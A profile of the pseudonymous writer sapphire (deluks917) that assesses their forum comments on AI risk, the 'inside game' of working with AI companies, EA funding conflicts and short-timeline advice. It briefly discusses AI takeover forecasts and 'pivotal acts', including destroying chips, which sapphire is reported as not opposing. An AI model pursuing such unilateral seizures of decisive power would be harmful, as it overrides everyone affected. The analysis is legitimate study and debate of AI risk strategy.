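# sapphire (deluks917) on AI risk, community strategy and betting on beliefs

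## Who sapphire is and where the views are recorded

The pseudonymous writer sapphire has posted since at least July 2017 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), two websites where people argue about reasoning, charity and the dangers of artificial intelligence. The account name, deluks917, still appears in the address of the writer's EA Forum profile. The posts are mainly about AI risk, how the effective altruism movement is run, and money. sapphire holds that people who feared AI made a mistake by working alongside the companies building it, and that the movement's dependence on a few funders and leaders explains this mistake. Before publishing either of these views, sapphire argued that people who think they reason well should place real bets on their conclusions.

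### The communities, the forums and the funder

LessWrong is a community blog about how to form accurate beliefs and act on them well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, founded it in March 2009. According to the EA Forum's reference page, it began with Yudkowsky's posts from *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog launched in 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson as the other main author. Yudkowsky arranged these posts into reading courses called "the Sequences", which many newcomers still start with. The rationalist community grew up around the site. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists the community's interests, including Bayesian epistemology (using probability theory to revise beliefs as evidence comes in), cognitive bias and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

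The community's other centre was Slate Star Codex, a blog by a psychiatrist writing under the pseudonym Scott Alexander. Alexander closed it in 2020 after a New York Times reporter said that a planned profile would have to include his real name. Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics* recounts the episode. Alexander later started a successor, Astral Codex Ten.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It overlaps heavily with the rationalist community. The EA Forum is its main public discussion site, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, runs it. Much of the movement's money has come through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was long the largest funder of EA causes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna mainly fund it. Open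 Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but sapphire's comments use the old name or "OpenPhil".

Readers on both forums vote posts and comments up or down, and an account's karma is roughly the sum of those votes. Votes from accounts with a lot of karma count for more. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so a reader can upvote a useful comment and still register disagreement with it.

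### A part in community spaces

The best evidence of what sapphire did in the community comes from an interview by the New York blogger Jacob Falkovich (2018), *deluks917 on online communities*. In it, sapphire describes finding the Sequences confusing on a first reading and understanding them only on a later one, and being convinced by about 2013 that AI might be dangerous, well before chatbots made the subject popular.

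According to the Falkovich interview, sapphire also created and moderated the Slate Star Codex Discord, a chat server divided into channels by topic. The work took a lot of time at first and less and less afterwards. Moderating taught sapphire that a space which attracts very unusual people tends to drive away more conventional ones, which sapphire saw as a basic problem for anyone running such a space. The role was not official, and *Open Thread 328* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's successor blog, still refers readers to an "unofficial" Discord.

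To draw people to the server, sapphire wrote a daily digest of recommended articles, with a short review or quotation for each. A longer version appeared on LessWrong as the *Bi-Weekly Rational Feed*. LessWrong's index lists issues from 9 and 24 July 2017, which each took about 15 minutes to read and received 14 and 10 karma respectively.

A 2017 issue of the *Bi-Weekly Rational Feed* shows what sapphire was reading about AI. Its highly recommended items include an assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, by Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy. Dewey put the chance that the institute's main line of research would prove highly useful at 10 per cent. Another item is a conversation with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, who thought that the most valuable safety research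 would also help with the problems of present-day systems. So sapphire was recommending the thinking of a funder and a future company head whose influence sapphire would later attack. Recommending an article isn't endorsing it, and the summaries are neutral, but they show that sapphire had followed these arguments for years before the later criticism.

In New York, sapphire hosted the local rationalist meetup, which Falkovich remarked in 2018 "now often takes place in your apartment". LessWrong's *NYC meetup group* (2018) describes meetings every Tuesday in lower Manhattan, with sessions on decision theory, productivity and the replication crisis in psychology, and occasional board games. It is unclear whether sapphire ever helped to organise the group. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias New York City* lists three other people as organisers, including Falkovich.

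In posts about money, sapphire also mentions giving investment advice on Discord, on Facebook and in EA investing groups. sapphire went to LessOnline, a gathering for rationalist bloggers and their readers, and to Manifest, a conference about prediction markets (where people trade on the outcome of future events), and reported having a very good time talking about finance, among other things. sapphire found arguments about EA harder to stay out of, because sapphire felt "responsible for" the movement and "invested in" it.

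The EA Forum's moderators gave sapphire a warning and, two days later, a one-month ban for breaking forum norms multiple times. Both decisions probably date from February 2023 or later, because they appear in the comments after sapphire's remark on Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic, which Fortune (2023) covered on 4 February 2023.

### A few posts and many comments

sapphire has written a few full posts, mostly about money and mostly from 2021, but no book or long manifesto. The most important post for this report is *The EMH is False*, published on LessWrong on 18 March 2021. In it, sapphire treats the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) as the practical claim that people cannot systematically beat a broad index fund. LessWrong's *Efficient Market Hypothesis* page lists the post with 61 points and 83 comments, which is a lot of discussion for its score.

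Nearly all of sapphire's recorded views on AI and EA are in comments. A copy of the EA Forum profile stored in December 2025 shows 1,492 karma and 138 comments. That makes sapphire a regular, but not one of the forum's most prolific writers, some of whom have more than ten thousand karma. Many of the comments are a paragraph or less and typed fast, and in some sapphire is openly distressed.

Remarks like these are good evidence of what sapphire felt and thought at the time, weaker evidence of a considered position, and weaker still as evidence that their factual claims are true.

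In November 2024, a report to the US Congress recommended a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. sapphire responded with a comment describing a day spent in tears and asking, "How could we have done something so terrible." sapphire clearly and sincerely believed that EA shared the blame, and claimed that work from the EA world had laid the groundwork for an arms race with China even before the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a widely read case for American speed. sapphire did not name any such work. One reader asked whether there was any, since the consensus seemed to be against provoking a conflict between great powers. Another also thought the recommendations very bad but did not feel responsible for them. A historian of the movement could use the comment as a sign of how some members took the news, but would need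 other evidence for its causal claim.

Numbers in the comments need similar care. sapphire once wrote that effective altruists do not give away 10 per cent of their income until they earn around a million dollars a year. Henri Thunberg objected that about 8,000 people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income, and that very few of them could be earning a million. sapphire replied that the claim was about averages, meaning the income above which pledgers as a group give a tenth. Jeff Kaufman then checked the survey chart under discussion and saw the line for pledgers cross 10 per cent a little below $300,000, which makes the million-dollar figure more than three times too high. Kaufman also suspected that the line was poorly fitted, because small donations from people who earned less seemed to pull it down at higher incomes too. The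 looser complaint that many effective altruists don't give very much could still be true.

A similar exchange took place in 2025, when 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced that it would concentrate on AI. sapphire commented that this was hardly a change, because EA institutions had favoured AI for a long time, and many editions of the movement's introductory handbook had used much of the space given to other causes to argue for work on AI instead. Sarah Cheng, who had taught the introductory course from the previous edition, recalled that AI "basically didn't come up" until the week on the long-term future. Cheng was describing only one of the editions covered by sapphire's claim, so the exchange doesn't settle whether EA institutions had long favoured AI. It does suggest that sapphire tends to state general impressions, often plausible ones, as if they had been measured.

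Karma doesn't help separate the sound claims from the others. A comment about EA's excessive trust in its leaders and funders earned about 60 points, while one dismissing most effective altruists as "not the real deal" earned 4. Readers may have found the first better argued or just liked it more.

Sapphire's complaint about leaders appears on both forums, in different years and in response to different events, so it is fair to call it a settled view. Sapphire's advice about what to do is less stable. In an older EA Forum comment, sapphire described trying for years not to contribute to dangerous AI, before deciding on a different approach. If AI was hard to align (to make it pursue what people intend), sapphire reasoned, everyone would die anyway, so it was better to hope that alignment was easy and try to steer events. In later comments, sapphire writes much more about who was at fault.

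Some of sapphire's comments are calm and practical. On LessWrong, sapphire listed recommendations for people who expect short timelines, meaning those who think AI able to do most of what people can do is only a few years away. One was to avoid tying up money in plans that are hard to get out of, except perhaps housing. Nikola Jurkovic, whose post had prompted the list, added a section on adaptability and resilience because of it.

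In the main autobiographical statement, sapphire reports two windfalls from cryptocurrency, a smaller one around 2017 and a large one in 2021, and says half of each, before tax, went to charity. This is self-reported from a pseudonymous account, but it matters to the argument because sapphire offers it as a reason to take a harsh critic of the movement seriously.

### Acting on what one believes

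The common idea in these writings is that people should act on what they believe. In the 2018 interview, sapphire gave an early version of it, praising the rationalist community for "the will to think", meaning a readiness to work things out for oneself instead of leaving them to experts. To illustrate this, sapphire used a Scott Alexander story about an earring that gives its wearer excellent advice. Its first advice is to take it off. Wearers who ignore this and follow its later advice do well, but their brains waste away. To sapphire, the earring was "something like the efficient market". Two friends could spend an evening discussing the world chess championship, or they could look up the betting odds and conclude that the odds already reflected anything they might say. Sapphire disliked the second approach, even though it would probably give the better forecast.

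By March 2021, sapphire had come to think that deference was losing people money as well as being bad for the mind. *The EMH is False* argues that rationalists had been right about important things but "were way too modest and did not bet on our beliefs". On this account, modesty keeps people from acting on correct conclusions.

The other obstacle, which sapphire raises when discussing AI, is closeness to power. "Most EAs want to be rich and close to power," sapphire wrote in 2025, with early employees of AI companies in mind. Sapphire accuses people who believed AI could be catastrophic of finding reasons to join the companies building it, reasons that were suspiciously good for their careers.

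Many of the people who went to work at those companies could say that they too were acting boldly on their beliefs, because they thought the technology was coming and wanted careful people involved. They pass the test of courage, but sapphire has a second test, set out in a comment about leading figures in EA who had attempted things that were hard, very harmful to get wrong and, as it turned out, beyond them. From this, sapphire learned to prefer wild projects whose failure would "only hurt me", or people who chose to follow the example. Betting one's own savings meets that condition, but helping to build a technology that might kill everyone does not, whatever the builder sincerely believes. A confident writer who gives investment advice to friends and strangers, some of whom take it, falls between these cases and is harder to judge.

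## The case against working with AI companies

Sapphire's central charge is that people who feared AI helped to build it. Their strategy, which sapphire calls the "inside game", was to make AI safer by working in, funding or keeping good relations with the companies that develop it. The case against this strategy is scattered over comments from early 2023 to the end of 2024. Most of the dates are approximate, because they rest on the order in which sapphire's profiles list the comments. Put together, the argument runs:

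1. People worried about AI helped to found, staff and fund the leading AI companies.
2. Their help made AI advance faster than it would have done otherwise.
3. They did not gain enough influence over the companies to make the technology safe.
4. So the inside game did more harm than good, and the people who promoted it chose wrongly.

### Companies "downstream of AI safety"

Around March 2023, sapphire wrote on the EA Forum that "the top 2-3 current AI labs are all downstream of AI safety", but in the same sentence declined to go as far as "more than anyone". A reply took the labs to be OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The phrase "more than anyone" probably alluded to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written that February that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped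 DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

The claim is largely accurate as history, though "downstream" covers very different degrees of dependence. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to Google, and Open Philanthropy gave it an early grant. DeepMind was the least dependent, although one of its founders had written about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and people from Yudkowsky's circle introduced the company to investors.

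One reader replied that sapphire had to consider what would have happened without these companies. The same talent might all have worked at Google or Meta, the reader argued, with much less of a safety culture. This is a good objection for OpenAI and Anthropic, but an odd one for DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014.

At about the same time, sapphire described being depressed that progress was so rapid and that the "safety gameboard" was in such a bad state, and angry at those who had contributed, including many longtermist organisations (those that prioritise the far future). This description of a mood contains the next two steps of the argument, that AI was moving too fast and that the people who had meant to make it safe were badly placed to do so. Another forum user, wolframhead, explained the harm more fully, arguing that if EA's overall effect had been negative, its effect on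 AI timelines was the reason. Wolframhead thought that working to advance AI capabilities in 2020 had done a lot of harm, but that taking such a job now might be acceptable because the technology was already out. Sapphire doesn't draw this distinction but should have, because an early researcher at a small company can change its course far more than its thousandth employee can.

### "Inside game"

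The term comes from a LessWrong comment of about late 2023, in which sapphire called the two communities' inside game "genuinely embarrassing to me as a longtime community member". Sapphire compared the people involved to quokkas, small Australian marsupials with a reputation for trusting everyone. If the date is right, the comment came close to the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then had to reinstate him. Two of the board's members had ties to EA, and both lost their seats. Sapphire doesn't mention the episode, but it is about the clearest case of insiders holding formal power over an AI company and being unable to use it.

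An early advocate of the strategy replied that people who work inside AI companies probably learn how things work and what will matter in ways that outsiders can't. The advocate also doubted that the community's entire strategy was to work with AI companies. Some members were openly hostile to OpenAI, and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, had protested outside its offices. The advocate belonged to Pause AI and saw no contradiction in supporting both approaches.

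The point about knowledge is right, but inside knowledge does little good if confidentiality stops people from sharing it or their managers ignore it. Outsiders can sometimes get it too. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how staff of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent months with deep access to Anthropic to find out how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR needed Anthropic's consent, and staying on good enough terms to get it is itself a form of inside game.

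Sapphire was right that the mainstream of the community favoured an inside game while the AI companies were growing up, though it had begun to split by late 2023, as the early advocate said. The best evidence for the earlier years comes from a defender of the strategy. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 the conventional wisdom was that a worldwide pause had little chance and that it was better to prepare for a race, with safety-minded companies as far in front as possible. Pause AI started only in 2023, after the companies on sapphire's list had taken the lead. By 2026 it had a conference where, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, local organisers learned to lobby and then went out to protest.

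In early 2023, sapphire complained that EA strongly prioritised good relations with AI companies and would never really oppose them. A user called Sabs replied that this didn't seem like a bad approach, because otherwise people would largely ignore EA. By mid-2024, sapphire wanted everyone who had promoted working at these companies to retire from leadership.

### What would settle the counterfactual

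How much the safety-minded founders and staff sped up AI development depends on who would have done the same work without them, and how soon. The evidence is mixed. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so the basic idea did not come from a company founded out of fear of AI. But OpenAI was the quickest to build very large models on it, and several of the people behind GPT-3, its 2020 language model, went on to found Anthropic. Google had capable chatbots but was slow to release them until ChatGPT succeeded. So if the same people had worked at Google, they might have cared less about safety and still set off a slower race.

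Better evidence could come from Google's and Meta's internal records for 2019 to 2022, which would show how close they were to comparable models and whether they intended to release them. Researchers who joined OpenAI or Anthropic because of safety could say where they would have worked instead, and investors could say whether they would have backed founders without a safety mission. If the nearest rival was a few months behind, the inside game brought such models forward by only a few months, but if it was years behind or unwilling to release anything, sapphire's second step is true and important.

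In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) opposes the company's strategy overall but lists points in its favour: Anthropic has probably led its competitors to improve some of their safety practices, its models show less ordinary misbehaviour than OpenAI's, and commercial success gives it influence over policy. The comparison with OpenAI is a weaker defence than it seems, because sapphire counts OpenAI among the companies that safety-minded people helped to create. A defender has to show that the industry as a whole is safer than it would have been without either company, and nobody can observe that alternative.

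Knowing how much the inside game sped up AI would not settle how much the lost time was worth. A defender could grant that it brought powerful AI forward by two years but reply that two more years of inattention would have been worth little, since most governments ignored the danger until ChatGPT appeared. Sapphire would need to show that somebody would have used the time well.

Events in 2026 have made Anthropic's speed harder to dismiss. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have found anything from 1.3 to 3 times surprising. METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's founders started the company because they feared AI, and it is now among the companies moving fastest. That fits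 sapphire's argument but doesn't prove its second step, which requires comparing the speed of the whole field with and without Anthropic.

### The arms-race comments

The November 2024 report that called for a Manhattan Project for AI was almost certainly the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The commission recommended that Congress fund a race to human-level AI, but its recommendations are not binding.

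Sapphire called an arms race "about the least safe way to approach" AI and said it also made war more likely. Sapphire held EA partly responsible for the race because of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, and earlier work that sapphire did not name.

The reader who asked for an example of that earlier work, akash, accepted that the essay had probably been influential but doubted that "we" had made Aschenbrenner write its chapter on competition with China the way it was written. Without an example, akash has the stronger argument about the charge as sapphire put it. A different version of the charge would survive, which is that people who warn governments that AI will be powerful enough to end the world are also telling them that it will be powerful enough to dominate the world, and a general may notice only the second point. EA writers could have contributed to an arms race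 in this way without recommending one. Sapphire didn't make that argument, and it would be hard to test, because governments can also learn how powerful AI is from the companies selling it.

Michael Dickens, a reader, disliked the recommendations but felt no responsibility for them. Dickens wrote that it might have been possible to do more to prevent them, but it wasn't obvious what. The two disagree about what "we" can mean. Sapphire treats the movement as sinning collectively, while Dickens asks what a particular member did or could have done, which can't be determined from membership alone.

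Another commenter saw very little evidence that China was racing to human-level AI, and compared the report to the "missile gap", the false belief in 1950s America that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. If China was not racing, the report's advice to Congress to win the race could start one.

### Playing for the easy case

Sapphire's view of the odds, from around March 2023, is in tension with this blame. By then sapphire had decided to hope that alignment was easy and to try to steer events, and had written off the futures in which alignment was hard as "lost cause timelines".

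A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. Suppose that steering raises the chance of survival by e if alignment is easy and does nothing if it is hard, while work on the hard problem raises the chance by h if alignment is hard and does nothing if it is easy. Then steering is the better choice when

(1 − p) × e > p × h.

Sapphire assumes that h is practically zero, in which case steering is the better choice unless alignment is certain to be hard. But even a small h can change the answer. If p is 90 per cent and e is 10 percentage points, steering adds 1 point to the chance of survival. Work on the hard problem adds 0.9 points if h is 1 point, but 1.8 points if h is 2.

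Tamsin Leake, who works on alignment, disputed the assumption about h, replying that alignment was still very likely to be hard and that in that case "we need my plan". Sapphire had also said that the aim was a positive impact and not "dignity points", Yudkowsky's term for improvements in humanity's chances even when they are poor. Leake answered that the two were the same.

Leake added that the difficulty of alignment is a "logical fact" and not an "indexical location". Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where one is, like that of a traveller who wakes on a train and doesn't know which town is outside. Logical uncertainty is about a fact that is the same everywhere, such as a distant digit of pi. If alignment is hard, it is hard in every possible future. This doesn't change the inequality, because expected value treats a probability the same way whatever its source. But it means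 that someone who bets on alignment being easy can't take comfort in the thought that some futures will certainly be saved, since the bet succeeds in every future or in none.

The larger problem for sapphire is that the argument supports working with the companies. If one should act as though alignment were easy, careful people inside the leading companies are in a good position to steer. CA23 almost concedes this, saying that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. Sapphire can still say that joining the companies was wrong in 2016 and that steering was the only option left by 2023. But that complaint is about the past, and it gives much less guidance to a young researcher choosing a job today.

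In principle, sapphire doesn't object to using decisive power either. A pivotal act, another of Yudkowsky's terms, is a single action that greatly improves humanity's prospects. The usual example is a group that builds powerful AI first and uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, perhaps by destroying the world's advanced computer chips. In early 2024 sapphire was "not particularly against pivotal acts", if people were reasonable about them, and would not have been shocked to learn that Altman was planning one. This is hard to reconcile with sapphire's preference for projects whose failure hurts only the person who tries them, because other people can't opt out of a pivotal act and a failed one could mean war or worse. Sapphire's position depends entirely on what counts as "reasonable", which sapphire doesn't explain.

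### Advice for short timelines

In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which took the end of 2027 as the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jurkovic defined AGI as AI that could do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. The post first advised readers to join the few places that would have leverage over events, so it favoured seeking influence from the inside.

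The list that sapphire left underneath was mostly for people without special connections. It advised against tying up money, except in housing, because "land on Holy Terra" (a joking name for Earth) would stay valuable in many futures. It also advised readers to prepare inwardly, through meditation, church or whatever suited them, and to talk to the people they loved. Sapphire also favoured betting on the chip-maker Nvidia through options that would pay out only if its shares rose enormously.

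Jeremiah England doubted the exception for housing. Automation could quickly lower the value of a house by making construction cheap. Residential land gets most of its value from nearby jobs and infrastructure, so if many people moved away, a particular plot could lose most of its value even while land in general went up.

Another reader agreed with most of the list but not with investing in Nvidia. The reader thought money would do more good per dollar at groups trying to slow AI down, such as Pause AI, even from an entirely selfish point of view, presumably because money is useless to someone who is dead. Someone replied that one could invest first and donate a larger sum later, and that investments under about $10 million would hardly affect the speed of AI. The reader answered that $10 million sounded like a lot for a group of that kind. If timelines are short, the reader has the stronger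 position, because a campaign needs money before the event it hopes to prevent and investment gains may come too late to spend.

Sapphire advised people with connections and skill to try instead to get the AI companies nationalised as fast as possible. Weeks earlier, sapphire had wept over a proposal for a government AI programme. The two positions are compatible if the programme's purpose is what matters, and sapphire did hope that a national project would have a mandate to align AI for everyone and might slow progress somewhat. But a government that takes over AI companies because it fears China has a strong reason to hurry. In Jurkovic's own scenario, the US government locks the companies down in late 2026, and progress continues at a similar pace because of the race with other nuclear powers. Sapphire also warned readers against violence, which would discredit whatever cause it claimed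 to serve.

### The dispute in 2026

Forecasts have swung widely since then. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median date for AGI later, to the end of 2029, because AI had had less effect in 2025 than expected. On 17 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, an edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* returned the date to about the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027. In August, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause, though many people remain sceptical.

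Sapphire's sense of urgency at the end of 2024 therefore looks better now than it did in early 2026. A median that moves two years and back within a year is also a good reason to prefer advice that does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, such as keeping savings easy to reach rather than staking them on far-off options.

The dispute over working inside AI companies has become central to the community. Safety-minded people still join the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder, after leading its team on the potential impact of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Alexander defends such people against the view, which *Against SURA* calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", that safety-minded companies should stop and their employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. Alexander wants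 a global pause too, but if that fails, he wants the careful companies to keep their lead and use the time for alignment research at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up.

The replies come close to sapphire's position and give more argument for it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback is in practice the ordinary racer's plan, in which the good side must accelerate because it is the good side. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But he grants that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would then have to come through the companies, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. It is also the strongest point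 against sapphire, who says little in the comments about what should happen if the careful people leave and the race goes on.

CA23 questions whether the fallback can work even on its own terms, since Anthropic seems likely to have less than a month's lead to use. If so, the main benefit expected from the inside game is very small. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the caution that went with the strategy, arguing that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation and that bringing in the public is not very dangerous.

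Some of the newest proposals need people both inside and outside the companies. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) now urges most non-technical people to press the companies for a pause or much slower development within six to twelve months, or to lobby California or Washington for one. Jurkovic also says employees should give outside evaluators the access and staff time they need. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that one company stop its work on capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Its safety-minded employees would keep their jobs, and the company would risk part of its lead to learn whether its rivals would stop too.

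## Money, leadership and reform in effective altruism

Sapphire's explanation for the inside game starts with money. In an EA Forum comment from early 2023, sapphire described friendliness to power, especially the power of technology companies, as EA's "meta-strategy". Technology billionaires fund the movement, which recruits at elite universities and puts great weight on good relations with AI companies. Sapphire concluded that EA "just isn't going to be genuinely critical or antagonistic" toward groups it depends on for support and status. If so, the inside game was the only strategy open to the movement, whatever its merits.

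The premises are roughly right. A few rich donors supply most of the funding, though Sapphire's claim that "all" of it came from technology billionaires overlooks thousands of ordinary donors. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* describes EA work as usually dependent on a few closely connected funders, mainly Open Philanthropy and, before its collapse, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As for recruitment, Holly Elmore, who now runs the campaign group PauseAI US, describes her organising at Harvard in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an account of her decade as an EA leader.

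The conclusion is less secure. A poll of EA Forum users, quoted in the discussion of *Influence from within on AI doesn't work*, found that 13 per cent wanted AGI never to be built, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event or threshold was reached. Only 5 per cent wanted to accelerate. About 60 per cent of respondents therefore held views the AI companies would dislike, but people who answer forum polls don't decide who gets grants. Sapphire's claim is better supported for institutions that need the funders' money than for everyone who calls themselves an effective altruist.

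Sabs accepted sapphire's description and defended the bargain, replying that people would ignore EA if it behaved otherwise. Whether the bargain is good depends on whether EA ever uses its access to tell the companies something they don't want to hear. Another reader, sergeivolodin, compared the movement to Russian medical charities that have to profess support for the government. The charities help a few patients, but their critics say they also help the state pretend that the health service works. Safety research paid for by an AI company could reassure the public in the same way, even if it is good.

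### The conflicts of interest

*Criticism is sanctified in EA* (Elmore, 2024) argued that the movement protects its critics and punishes people who try to do things. Sapphire replied in October 2024 that EA had trusted its actual leaders far too much, and gave two examples by name.

One was Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. Sapphire pointed out that Karnofsky, "a major driver of EA AI policy", was married to the sister of Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic. This is true, and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is also a founder of Anthropic and its president.

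Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationship years earlier, when it published its reasons for a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. It wrote that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were then both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky took the OpenAI board seat that came with the grant, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence over safety and governance. He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict because Daniela Amodei had helped launch Anthropic, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

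Disclosing the conflict gave outsiders reason to be careful with the funder's judgment, but it didn't improve that judgment, and two of the funder's own technical advisers worked for the company receiving the grant. A small charity with no other large funder to turn to could do little with the information anyway.

Sapphire's other example was Dustin Moskovitz. Sapphire said he had "tons of ties, including financial, to the AI industry" and, with Cari Tuna, controlled almost all EA institutions. Sapphire listed no holdings, but Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors when it announced its first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna have promised to give away most of their fortune, so a rise in Anthropic's value should mostly mean larger grants. Personal greed is therefore a poor explanation, but an institutional interest remains, because the money available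 for grants depends partly on the success of a company that some grantees are supposed to watch.

The couple can stop their funding, but "control" is too strong a word for that. In the same comment, sapphire called Open Philanthropy "quite capricious". When a reader asked in what way, Davis Kingsley cited the recent decision by Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, to withdraw from several causes without publicly naming all of them. Good Ventures put these at less than 5 per cent of its annual grant-making, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the surprise. That share may still be nearly all the income of the groups that lose it, and the groups that kept their grants will have noticed the withdrawal.

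Anthropic may soon matter more to EA's finances than it did when sapphire was writing. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* discusses a vast new source of funding connected with the company. Its author thinks the money will probably do good and doesn't sense the corruption of the FTX years, but is uneasy that money and power align so closely with what people judge most valuable. If Anthropic money comes to rival Moskovitz's, sapphire's description will fit the movement better than it did in 2023.

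Sapphire thought the conflicts explained "a lot" of EA's approach to AI policy, but none of this shows that they caused the strategy. Another explanation is that a small group of people became convinced early on that AI was dangerous, then befriended, married, hired and funded one another because hardly anyone else was interested. The shared belief would then have produced both the relationships and the inside game. Plenty of people without shares or relatives in AI companies also favoured the strategy, though some may have been deferring to people who had both.

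Financial ties don't always keep people quiet, either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the Anthropic funding round that Moskovitz joined, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But Tallinn is a rich investor who doesn't depend on grants. The conflicts of interest probably made the inside game easier to adopt and harder to abandon. To show more than that, sapphire would need examples of funders rejecting advice or grantees softening their criticism, and the comments give none.

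### Who gets criticised

Sapphire's complaint about criticism follows from the one about money. "Criticism of the locally powerful is undersupplied," sapphire wrote, while "criticism of random people is very oversupplied". When sapphire applied for a grant from the Future Fund, a charitable fund that FTX paid for, the fund raised concerns about possible harms from the project that sapphire thought extremely unlikely, while FTX itself was committing an enormous fraud.

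It's a good story, but the fund was right to ask what could go wrong. Anyone applying sapphire's own rule, which is to prefer projects whose failure hurts only the person who tries them, would have to ask the same thing. The problem was that applicants had to account for remote dangers, while few of them were in a position to ask the fund where its money came from, and an applicant who did ask might have looked ungrateful.

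Several replies to Elmore qualify the idea that powerful people escape criticism. Lorenzo Buonanno noted that Moskovitz claimed to write less on the forum because of attacks from effective altruists, and had decided to be "less legible instead". Criticism had therefore changed at least one powerful person's behaviour, in a way that made him harder to hold to account. Ben Millwood thought the forum gives a distorted picture because it hosts most of EA's criticism but not most of its work.

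A user called ethai came closest to defending sapphire's point successfully, observing that high-status critics can easily shut down a small or new project but not an established one. Powerful people could then receive the most criticism and still be the least affected by it. For example, Moskovitz can stop posting and still make grants, while a beginner may give up a project that gets a hostile reception.

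Sapphire held that EA had been far too critical of "people like Holly" (Elmore). Elmore later stopped commenting on the forum, except on her organisation's business, after moderators reprimanded her for being upset that many of its readers were "the problem". This looks like the movement punishing an opponent of the AI companies, but Elmore, who had complained about excessive criticism, was also criticising others a good deal. Another user, titotal, warned in reply to Elmore's post that EA has no equivalent of peer review or fact-checkers and relies on readers to point out mistakes. A rule against criticising ordinary members would weaken that check, since they make mistakes too.

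In an earlier comment, sapphire said that posts criticising EA had been welcome because they posed no real risk to the power structure. This is plausible, but hard to test, because sapphire can call any tolerated criticism harmless and count any suppressed criticism as confirmation. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* makes a more definite claim, that raising deep criticisms drastically reduces one's chances of funding, and gives this as a reason why critics use pseudonyms. Its evidence is contextual. Comparing grant decisions for applicants who had and hadn't published such criticism would provide far better evidence, but only the funders could do this.

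### A hierarchy or a circle of allies

Sapphire also called EA "intensely hierarchical" and argued that people can't usually be honest with someone they depend on. One reader was puzzled, having found the organisations fairly flat and very tolerant of people who contradicted authority. Sapphire replied that this was the public image and recommended a comment by Buck, another forum user, who accepted that a tightly knit group led and influenced many EA organisations and that its members regarded one another as allies.

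After reading the answer, the reader now agreed with sapphire's underlying point but was persuaded that EA was *not* hierarchical. A small group of people knew one another, worked across the core organisations and influenced much of the funding. But there was no middle management, no corporate ladder and, as far as the reader had seen, no office politics.

The reader's description is more accurate, and in some ways more worrying. A person who falls out with one member of a circle of allies may find that everyone else they could appeal to is that member's friend, whereas an employee in a hierarchy can go over a manager's head. Sapphire also saw signs of rank in how the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, chooses whom to invite. It invites people it considers especially promising or influential, and weighs whether others would lower the quality of the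 conversations. In another comment, sapphire evidently said that two people hold almost all the power.

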